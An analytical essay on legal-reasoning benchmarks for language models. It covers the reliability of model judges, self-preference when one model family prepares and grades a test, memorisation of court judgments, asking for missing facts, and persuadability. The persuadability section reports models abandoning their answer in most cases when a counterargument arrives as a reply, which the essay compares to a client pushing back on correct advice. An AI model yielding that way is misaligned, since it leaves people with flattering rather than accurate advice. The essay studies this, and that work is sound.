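The graders in the top row never give the same answer the same mark, while those in the bottom row do so half the time. Alpha is still far higher in the top row because the graders there agree on which answers are good.

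In the European study, the law students' marks for completeness were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but their alpha was 0.09. Alpha was low because nearly all the marks were 4 or 5, so chance alone would have produced almost as much agreement.

The three model judges reached 0.41 on the same measure, but only 0.08 on conciseness. Each judge's completeness marks correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are consistent with one another but cannot replace people.

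The conclusion is reasonable as a warning, but if bunched marks explain the students' low alpha, they also help explain the weak correlation, since no grader can closely track an average that barely varies. A fairer test would include some bad answers so that the marks vary more.

### When model judges can be trusted

Lawyers and models agreed much more in LEGIT. Two groups of licensed Korean lawyers graded 44 answers and reached an alpha of 0.87. The GPT and Gemini models agreed with the lawyers at 0.62 to 0.74. Agreement was lower for smaller models, at 0.53 for the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and 0.20 for the 4-billion-parameter version.

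The grading models mostly erred by giving credit for issues that the lawyers considered missing or wrong, often because the answer mentioned a similar but different legal concept. Such grading raises every tested model's score, and most of all the scores of models that write about the right area of law without getting the point exactly right.

To see whether the rubric mattered, Lee and colleagues asked the same models for one overall mark from 0 to 10, giving them the full judgment and a description of what 0, 3, 7 and 10 meant. The models agreed with one another less than when they graded against the list of issues. This comparison doesn't measure agreement with lawyers, but one would expect the result. For a narrow item, a grader only has to decide whether the answer says that the death was external, while an overall mark also requires deciding how much that matters beside everything else.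 Small disagreements about single items also tend to cancel out in the total.

However, narrow items discard information, which Nagl points out is partly why simpler labels raise agreement. Two lawyers may both tick "discusses whether the cause was external" for a brilliant paragraph and for a dull one. The scoring rule also partly explains the figure of 0.87, which measures agreement on total scores. The right order alone moves a total by 5 points, which spreads the scores widely, so 0.87 is not directly comparable with the European students' 0.09.

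Akarajaradwong and colleagues had three human examiners and three model judges mark the same 15 essays from the Thai mock bar exam, using the same instructions. The model judges agreed with one another far more than the examiners did, but the result looks different when broken down by question.

| Essays | Examiners' alpha | Model judges' alpha |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| The question about the refrigerators (5 essays) | −0.34 | 0.68 |
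| The other two questions (10 essays) | 0.75 | 0.75 |

On two of the three questions, people and models were equally consistent. The whole difference comes from the remaining question, where one examiner treated a missing section number as decisive and the other two did not. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues extended the test to 26 model judges, 22 came close to the majority's marks on the disputed essays, and none consistently gave marks as low as the strict examiner's. This high agreement means that the models shared one reading of an unclear rule, but it doesn't show that the strict reading was wrong.

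The extended test also showed that some models were plainly unsuitable as graders. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave every essay either 3.5 or 7.5. GPT-5.4 Mini marked the reasoning in the disputed essays as wrong or incomplete but still gave them 7.5 or 8 because the final answer was right. An average would hide such problems, but a researcher can find them by reading the individual marks and comments.

The worst failure comes from Poland. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models sit the exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes about government purchasing. In the written part, candidates draft a judgment. To pass, they need at least 50 points out of 100 and no "cardinal" error, which fails them whatever their total. The official committee and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, both marked the models' judgments. GPT-4o had the marking criteria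 and the correct legal analysis.

| | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of legal provisions (of 30), committee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Use of legal provisions (of 30), GPT-4o | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (of 30), committee | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Analysis of the facts (of 30), GPT-4o | 27 | 27 | 25 |
| Total (of 100), committee | 37 | 30 | 8 |
| Total (of 100), GPT-4o | 88 | 90 | 85 |

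The committee would have failed all three for cardinal errors. It found citations of provisions that don't exist and said that GPT-4.1 had invented a legal problem. GPT-4o, the model judge, missed nearly all of this and barely distinguished the best judgment from one that the committee considered hopeless. Committee members said that GPT-4.1's text looked authentic at first glance, so its style may have misled GPT-4o as well.

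Three texts and one older judge can't show how common such failures are. The criteria were also broad. One, worth 30 points, was whether the judgment used existing, necessary and applicable law. Scoring eight such criteria is closer to giving eight overall marks than to checking a list of narrow items. A program that looked up each cited article would at least have caught the ones that don't exist.

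Other comparisons support writing a rubric for each task, with exceptions. Nagl describes a test on German law exams in which GPT-5 received the examiner's points scheme and a sample solution. Its agreement with human marks rose from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.1, given the same material, agreed less with the human marks.

The strongest evidence against rubrics comes from a study in which practising attorneys assessed answers written at three levels of quality. Their rankings correlated with the intended order at 0.91 when they compared answers in pairs, but at only 0.15 when they used a rubric. The researchers created the levels by prompting a model to write better or worse, so the answers may have differed in general polish more than real answers do. Pairwise comparison also has a drawback for testing against a judgment,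 because it shows which answer is better but not whether either is good.

Model judges are therefore most reliable when each item is narrow, when lawyers have graded a sample of the same kind of answers, and when the result is a ranking. As Nagl notes, a model judge can rank every answer correctly and still mark all of them too high, so large gaps between models on NitiBench+ are more trustworthy than the marks themselves. The published check on its three judges used only the 15 essays, which cover partnerships and companies, while the benchmark covers 17 fields of law. A Thai examiner might not give Claude Fable 5.1 the 7.78 it scored with search, especially in fields such as tax or narcotics.

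### When a sound argument differs from the court's

All of these methods treat the court's opinion as the standard, so they unfairly penalize good arguments that the court did not adopt. In the lump-sum case, the Labour Court had a plausible theory, but a model that gave the same reasons would get at most 4 out of 10 on the Thai scale.

There is a good reason to grade a model's verdict against the court's. The Supreme Court settled what the Act meant in that dispute, and a lawyer who had promised the sister the money would have been wrong. This argument is weaker for LEGIT, whose judgments come from district courts that a higher court may correct. It also doesn't justify deducting marks from a model that reaches the court's result through different but sound reasoning.

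As Nagl explains, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1991 that examiners may not mark an exam candidate's solution wrong if it is defensible and argued consistently with weighty reasons. They may give it fewer points if the argument is weak. Language models that grade answers seem to handle this distinction poorly. In a German benchmark that compares answers with a reference solution, the model's grades differed most from those of human graders on presentation and on results reached by a different route from the reference solution.

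A rubric can give credit for an argument whatever its result, but the total score is then hard to work out. Suppose a rubric for the lump-sum case gives 4 points for deciding whether the Act or inheritance law governs, and 6 for explaining why the Act's list of heirs is closed. A model that makes a good case for inheritance law never reaches the second question, so it can't get more than 4 points out of 10. If the grader counts only the first question, the model gets full marks for less than half the work. Nagl, who raises this problem with a similar example, leaves the total to the examiner and suggests sending a person any answer that takes an unforeseen route.

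A model's reasoning sometimes differs from the court's because the model was not given the same information. In *Tergek*, the Court accepted that the interference was lawful because the parties did not dispute it, but their submissions were not included in the model's input. A grader comparing the two assessments would still count the difference against the model, unless someone had first removed the points that could not be inferred from that input.

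Nobody has measured how much all this changes the scores. If every model loses about the same number of points, rankings stay the same. But the strongest models may lose the most, since they are the most likely to find a good argument that the court did not use. Nagl found no automatic grader of legal answers that anyone had tested on defensible alternatives or follow-on errors.

### One model family in several roles

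Claude Opus 5 screened the cases for NitiBench+, Claude Fable 5 extracted the questions and answers, and Claude 4.6 Opus is one of the three judges. Claude Fable 5.1 has the top score, but models may give higher scores to answers written in their own style, and a question written by one Claude model may be easier for another to understand.

The design limits the effect of a biased judge. The other two judges come from Google and OpenAI, and the final mark is the median of the three. However high the Claude judge's mark is, the result can't exceed the higher of the other two. Google and OpenAI also have models in the ranking, so any favouritism should partly cancel out among the three companies. It could still disadvantage companies with no judge on the panel, such as DeepSeek and Meta.

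A small bias in the judges could still decide which model ranks first when scores are close. With the search tool, Claude Fable 5.1 leads the best model from another company by only 0.10 points. Its leads of 0.50 from memory and 0.35 with the court's sections are harder to explain by bias. Citation F1 is a partial check because a program calculates it. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol has the highest F1 in the search condition, but citations are only a small part of what the judges mark, so a different leader on that measure isn't evidence of bias.

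Other benchmarks have similar overlaps, with no clear sign of favouritism. Gemini 2.0 Flash built LEGIT's issue trees and graded the answers, and GPT-4.1 came first. In Poland, GPT-4o marked a Claude model above GPT-4.1, reversing the committee's order. In the European study, GPT-5.5 graded GPT-5.4, and its average marks were almost the same as the students'. In the Thai mock exam, Claude 4.6 Opus wrote three of the 15 essays it later marked. None of these studies was designed to detect favouritism, so they can't rule it out.

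The median also can't correct for effects introduced before grading. The reference answers in NitiBench+ are the court's own words, so they are unlikely to reflect a Claude style, but Claude models chose the cases and worded the questions. Akarajaradwong and colleagues could test for an effect by having another company's model write a second set of questions from the same judgments. If Claude Fable 5.1 still led on those questions with the Claude judge removed, the use of Claude models to prepare and grade the test would matter much less.

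## From benchmark score to legal competence

With a search tool, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 7.78 out of 10 on the Thai cases. To conclude from this that the model is competent at law, one has to accept four premises:

1. The model reasoned its way to its answers and did not remember the cases.
2. Questions from judgments resemble the work that lawyers do.
3. Skill on one court's cases carries over to other courts and fields of law.
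4. The score measures something beyond general ability.

If premise 4 is false, the model may still be competent, but a general test would have shown as much. If any of the others is false, the argument fails. (It also assumes that a good score means good reasoning, although a right answer can come with the wrong law or with poor reasons.)

### Did the model remember the case?

Courts publish their decisions, so the training data may well include them. A model trained on the lump-sum judgment could answer, without applying section 77 quater, that the sister gets nothing.

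Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 closed-book, only 0.64 points less than with the sections the court cited in the prompt. It may know the Thai statutes very well or remember some of the judgments, and the score alone can't show which. Its citations suggest that it knows the statutes, because it cites about twice as many sections as the court, while a model reciting a judgment should cite roughly the same ones. But a model could also remember only who won and work out the rest, including which sections to cite.

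One common safeguard is to keep the test secret, as Akarajaradwong and colleagues do with their 500 leaderboard cases. They also compared 13 open-weight models on these cases and on the 498 public ones. A model's two scores differed by 0.05 points on average and by 0.16 at most, and the models ranked in almost the same order on both sets.

The two sets are therefore about equally hard. If a future model does much better on the public cases than on the secret ones, it was probably trained on the public ones. But the comparison can't show that the 13 models reasoned, because both sets come from published judgments, and a model that had read every Thai judgment would do equally well on both. The comparison also leaves out the proprietary models, which have the highest scores.

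Using recent cases addresses this problem more directly, since a model can't have memorized a judgment issued after its training ended. It may still have memorized a lower court's ruling in the same dispute, and a model with web access may find the judgment online. Recent cases also stop working as a safeguard when a company releases a new model trained after they were decided. The Thai cases run from 1949 to 2026 and all have dates, so researchers could compare each model's scores on cases from before and after the end of its training. They would need an older model as a control, in case the newer cases are harder.

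Another option is to invent the dispute, so that there is no judgment to remember. For *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers wrote 413 questions on US law around new facts. A model can still remember the law, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered only 8.7% of the questions fully correctly without search tools, compared with 42.9% with them. The researchers conclude that the strongest models owe their lead to finding and reading legal sources. That is probably right, though the strict grading makes the drop look larger, because one missing element fails the whole answer. With partial credit, the same model fell from 85.4% to 63.0%.

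A researcher can also change a real case so that the right answer changes. Suppose the lump-sum dispute took place in 2016 and the prompt includes the amended section, which puts full sisters first when nobody on the original list is alive. The right answer is now yes. If a model answers yes, it has probably used the section, but if it still answers no, it may be recalling the real judgment.

Chen and colleagues asked models to name American cases from anonymised accounts. The scores are a poor measure of how many judgments a model can recognise, because naming the wrong case still gets 40 points. GPT-5 mini scored 74 out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42, but a DeepSeek model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 53. Such a small model is unlikely to remember more American case law than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

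### What a finished judgment leaves out

By the time a court writes its judgment, much of the lawyers' work is over. When the sister first went to a lawyer, she may not have known how long her sibling had paid contributions or whether her sibling had named a beneficiary. If a form naming someone had turned up, the two sides might have disputed whether it was genuine. The sister might have cared more about a quick answer than the money. She also had to choose what to ask for and on what grounds.

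A question based on the judgment removes all of this. The court has already weighed the evidence and filled in the facts, the claim is fixed, and nobody asks what the client wants. The court's account of the facts can even hint at the answer.

Invented questions may also leave out parts of legal work. Drozdov and colleagues chose questions with objective answers, which they acknowledge excludes strategy, negotiation, advising clients and judgment under uncertainty.

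The stages of legal work also depend on one another. *JurisBench* (2026), a benchmark that follows the stages of a case, reports that leading models do much worse when they carry out the whole process, because mistakes at one stage spread to the next. A test question drawn from a judgment skips most of the stages where such mistakes could begin.

### Noticing that a fact is missing

SG-LegalClarify, a benchmark of Singapore law, tests whether a model asks for missing facts, one of the skills that judgments leave out. *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) describes how Scale AI and a Singapore government agency built it. Legal professionals wrote 1,100 questions and left necessary facts out of 760 of them. Each of those 760 also has a complete version, which makes 1,860 scenarios in all. The model can question a simulated user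 before it answers.

In one example, a driver caught speeding on an expressway asks what the penalty will be. The answer depends on the type of vehicle, its speed and the driver's existing demerit points. A model that answers without first asking for these details has to assume them.

The researchers tested 19 models, and three model judges graded the answers. The table gives averages over all the models.

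| Result | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Incomplete scenarios in which the model asked nothing | 39 |
| Complete scenarios in which the model asked an unnecessary question | 28 |
| Relevant missing facts that the model asked about | 39 |
| Required points in the answer, without web search | 53.8 |
| Required points in the answer, with web search | 63.0 |

The models detected gaps to some extent. They produced questions in about 61% of the incomplete scenarios, roughly twice the rate for complete ones, but the questions were often about the wrong things or ended too early. With web search, the best model covered 77.8% of the required points, so the averages understate what the strongest models can do.

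Even when models with web search asked about every missing fact, they reached the right conclusion only 55.6% of the time. They reached a wrong one 32.1% of the time and no conclusion in the rest. These figures may overstate the models' ability, because it is easier to ask about every missing fact when there is only one, and legal questions with one missing fact may also be easier to answer.

*DLawBench* (2026), which simulates a consultation with a client over several turns, shows how the final advice can hide this weakness. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, scored 0.77 out of 1 for the facts it mentioned in its written memo, but only 0.36 for asking the follow-up and verification questions the case called for, so someone who read only the memo might think the interview had gone well.

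Models that don't ask for missing information tend to make assumptions instead. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), models had to decide whether a legal conclusion followed from a text. Their most common error was to say that it followed when the text left the matter open. The people who labelled the examples also disagreed mostly about whether a conclusion followed or was left open, because it is often unclear what a lawyer may take for granted. Programs that used formal logic tended to make the opposite error of treating a case as open because nobody had stated an obvious assumption.

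Judgments can still help test this skill if researchers remove facts from them. *A Benchmark for Long-Horizon Reasoning with Dispute Resolution*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, starts from real disputes and their outcomes, then removes single facts to create new versions. It grades open-ended legal research on ten criteria that experts helped to write. These cover practical usefulness as well as accuracy, relevance, reasoning and citations.

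In the Korean insurance dispute, for example, a researcher could remove the earlier fainting episodes, which would make the evidence for a medical cause much weaker. If a model remained just as confident in that cause, its answer would not be responding to the evidence, or might come from having memorized the case. Removing a fact therefore helps test the first premise as well as the second.

### Deciding between two advocates

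A judgment also summarises both sides' arguments in the court's own words, whereas in a live dispute one side may have a much better lawyer. A good judge has to be open to persuasion without simply favouring the side with the better lawyer.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested this on 15 appeals in which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They had four models write arguments for both sides. Twenty set-ups of other and overlapping models then decided the cases after reading one argument from each side, always by different advocates. For any two advocates, the researchers calculated:

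persuadability = difference between the two advocates' wins ÷ (2 × number of contests)

The result is 0 if each advocate wins half the time, (75 − 25) ÷ 200 = 0.25 if one wins 75 of 100 contests, and 0.5 if one always wins. The researchers assigned the sides at random, so an advocate couldn't keep winning just because it had the better case.

The stronger advocate won 58% to 70% of the time on average, depending on which model decided the case. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. Some of this advantage is desirable, because a better argument should win more often. But giving the advocates the arguments from the real case made little difference to these results, so better legal content may explain only part of the advantage.

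The order of the arguments should not affect the decision, but reversing it changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. Some of these changes must be random. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest figure, 11%, and gave its usual answer 92% of the time when it decided the cases repeatedly without any arguments. Two runs with that consistency can still disagree up to about 15% of the time, so the order may not have affected Gemini's decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, which allows for about 6% disagreement, but reversing the order changed 18% of its decisions.

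A low persuadability score isn't always a good sign. GPT-5 nano, at its lowest reasoning setting, had the lowest average persuadability, but its decision changed in 58% of trials. It seems to have been unable to tell the arguments apart.

In another experiment, each model decided a case and then read an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5, at its higher reasoning setting, changed its answer 11% of the time when it saw the case afresh with the argument, and 55% of the time when the argument came as a reply to its earlier answer. A client who pushes back against correct advice creates the second situation.

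All these models are from 2025 or early 2026, so newer ones may behave differently. Since the judges in these cases disagreed, a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake. Still, a benchmark that gives a model each case once, with the arguments in one fixed form, can't measure how much the answer depends on how the arguments are presented.

### Other courts and other fields

Scores on different legal tests are hard to compare because the percentages measure different things. On 13 October 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 88.56% to lead Vals AI's ranking on LegalBench, the tasks collected by Guha and colleagues. On 5 November, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 55.77% to lead the ranking for Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026). These scores don't show that models are 33 points worse at research.

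Most LegalBench questions have one short answer, often yes or no, so guessing earns many points. A Legal Research Bench answer scores zero unless it meets every requirement on a list, nine on average, and every source it cites passes a check. If a model met each of nine requirements 88.56% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all nine only 34% of the time. In practice, the models Drozdov and colleagues tested passed 41.8% of questions with six requirements or fewer, but 15.2% of those with 13 or more.

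Rankings are easier to compare than percentages. The table shows five models that took both tests.

| Model | LegalBench (%) | Legal Research Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 88.51 | 55.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 87.40 | 20.67 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.86 | 18.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.57 | 43.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.12 | 38.46 |

The top 11 models on LegalBench score within two points of one another. Ten of them also appear on Legal Research Bench, where their scores range from 18% to 55%. A high LegalBench score is therefore weak evidence that a model does legal research well. One reason is that LegalBench no longer separates strong models. GPT-4o, from 2024, is only about six points behind the leader. Another is that Guha and colleagues published the tasks in 2023, so newer models may have trained on them. Legal research also requires skill with search tools, which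 LegalBench doesn't test.

The Thai search condition is a closer match to the US research test, because the model has to find the law in both. By a rough calculation, the two rankings have a correlation of about 0.64 across 13 models whose names match on both leaderboards. Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon lead both. But GPT-6.1 Sol scores higher than Claude Haiku 5.5 on the Thai cases (7.28 against 4.62) and lower on US research (38.46% against 43.75%). The tools and reasoning settings also differ, so differences in the law don't explain all of the disagreement between the rankings.

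Scores can also vary by field of law. Vals AI reports average pass rates across all models of 48.8% for health law and 15.9% for family law. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 80% of the health questions and 14% of the family ones. There are only 22 family questions, so 14% means three passes, but the gap is too large to be mainly luck. On the Thai cases, by contrast, Claude Fable 5.1 scored between 7.16 and 8.17 in all 17 fields. Partial credit probably makes the Thai scores more even than they would be under an all-or-nothing rule.

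Legal Research Bench has no comparable result for lawyers, who might also fail many questions under such a strict rule. In an earlier study in Vals AI's *Industry Reports*, lawyers and four AI products answered 200 questions on US law, and graders assessed accuracy, among other things. According to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), the AI products were at least as accurate as the lawyers. That is evidence of competence at answering research questions, and a score of 55% on a stricter test a year later doesn't contradict it.

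### Legal skill or general ability?

Stronger models tend to do better at most tasks, so a legal ranking might only reflect general ability. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared their search scores with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, knowledge and work as an agent. For the 13 models with both scores, the rankings had a correlation of 0.67. Among the eight models that did best on the index, the correlation was only 0.19.

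Some models' ranks differed widely between the two tests. Claude Fable 5.1 rose from sixth on the index to first on Thai law, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from ninth to fifth. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from third to eighth.

The researchers conclude that a general index is enough to identify the right tier of models but not to choose among the best. This is sensible practical advice, but weaker evidence for a separate legal skill. With eight models, a correlation of 0.19 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The Claude models also used extended thinking on the index but not on the Thai leaderboard. In addition, a model can move up the Thai ranking because it reads Thai or uses the search tool well.

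Among the tests in the index, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, had the model ranking closest to the Thai one, with a correlation of 0.69. Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line, had the lowest correlation, at 0.14. This suggests that the Thai scores are more closely related to broad knowledge than to skill as a computer agent, though again there are only eight models.

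Better evidence for a specifically legal component comes from Germany, where Zubaer and colleagues found that models that recited provisions well also wrote better legal opinions, even after controlling for general ability. A good next step would be to test whether models that do better on Thai law than their general ability predicts also do better than predicted on German or American law. If they do, the tests measure something in common that an index of general ability misses.

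### What a score from judgments can support

Judgments are still a reasonable source of questions despite these objections. The disputes are real, and the parties cared enough about the answer to go to court. The court had to give reasons, which are public, so anyone who thinks a reference answer is wrong can read them and explain why. The authorities are also easy to check. In the lump-sum case, a reader can look up section 77 quater, see who is on the list and decide whether the court read it fairly.

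Judgments are also plentiful. Thai courts have published many thousands of decisions, and each already contains the judges' answer. Drozdov and colleagues, by contrast, needed about four hours of lawyers' time for each question, or some 1,650 hours in all. Researchers who use judgments still have to select and check the cases, but they can replace a leaked test with much less work than writing a new one would take.

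A good score supports claims that state the test conditions. The table shows how much more evidence broader claims require.

| Claim | Evidence needed beyond the score |
|---|---|
| The model often reaches a Thai high court's result when it has the facts and the right sections | None, if the claim is only about agreement with the court |
| It gets there by applying the sections | The right answer also changes when a researcher changes the facts or the law |
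| It is a better choice than another model for researching Thai law | A clear lead with the search tool that the user will have |
| It can research American law | A test on American law |
| It can advise someone like the sister | Tests of whether it asks for missing facts, weighs disputed evidence, finds out what she wants and holds to a correct answer when she objects |
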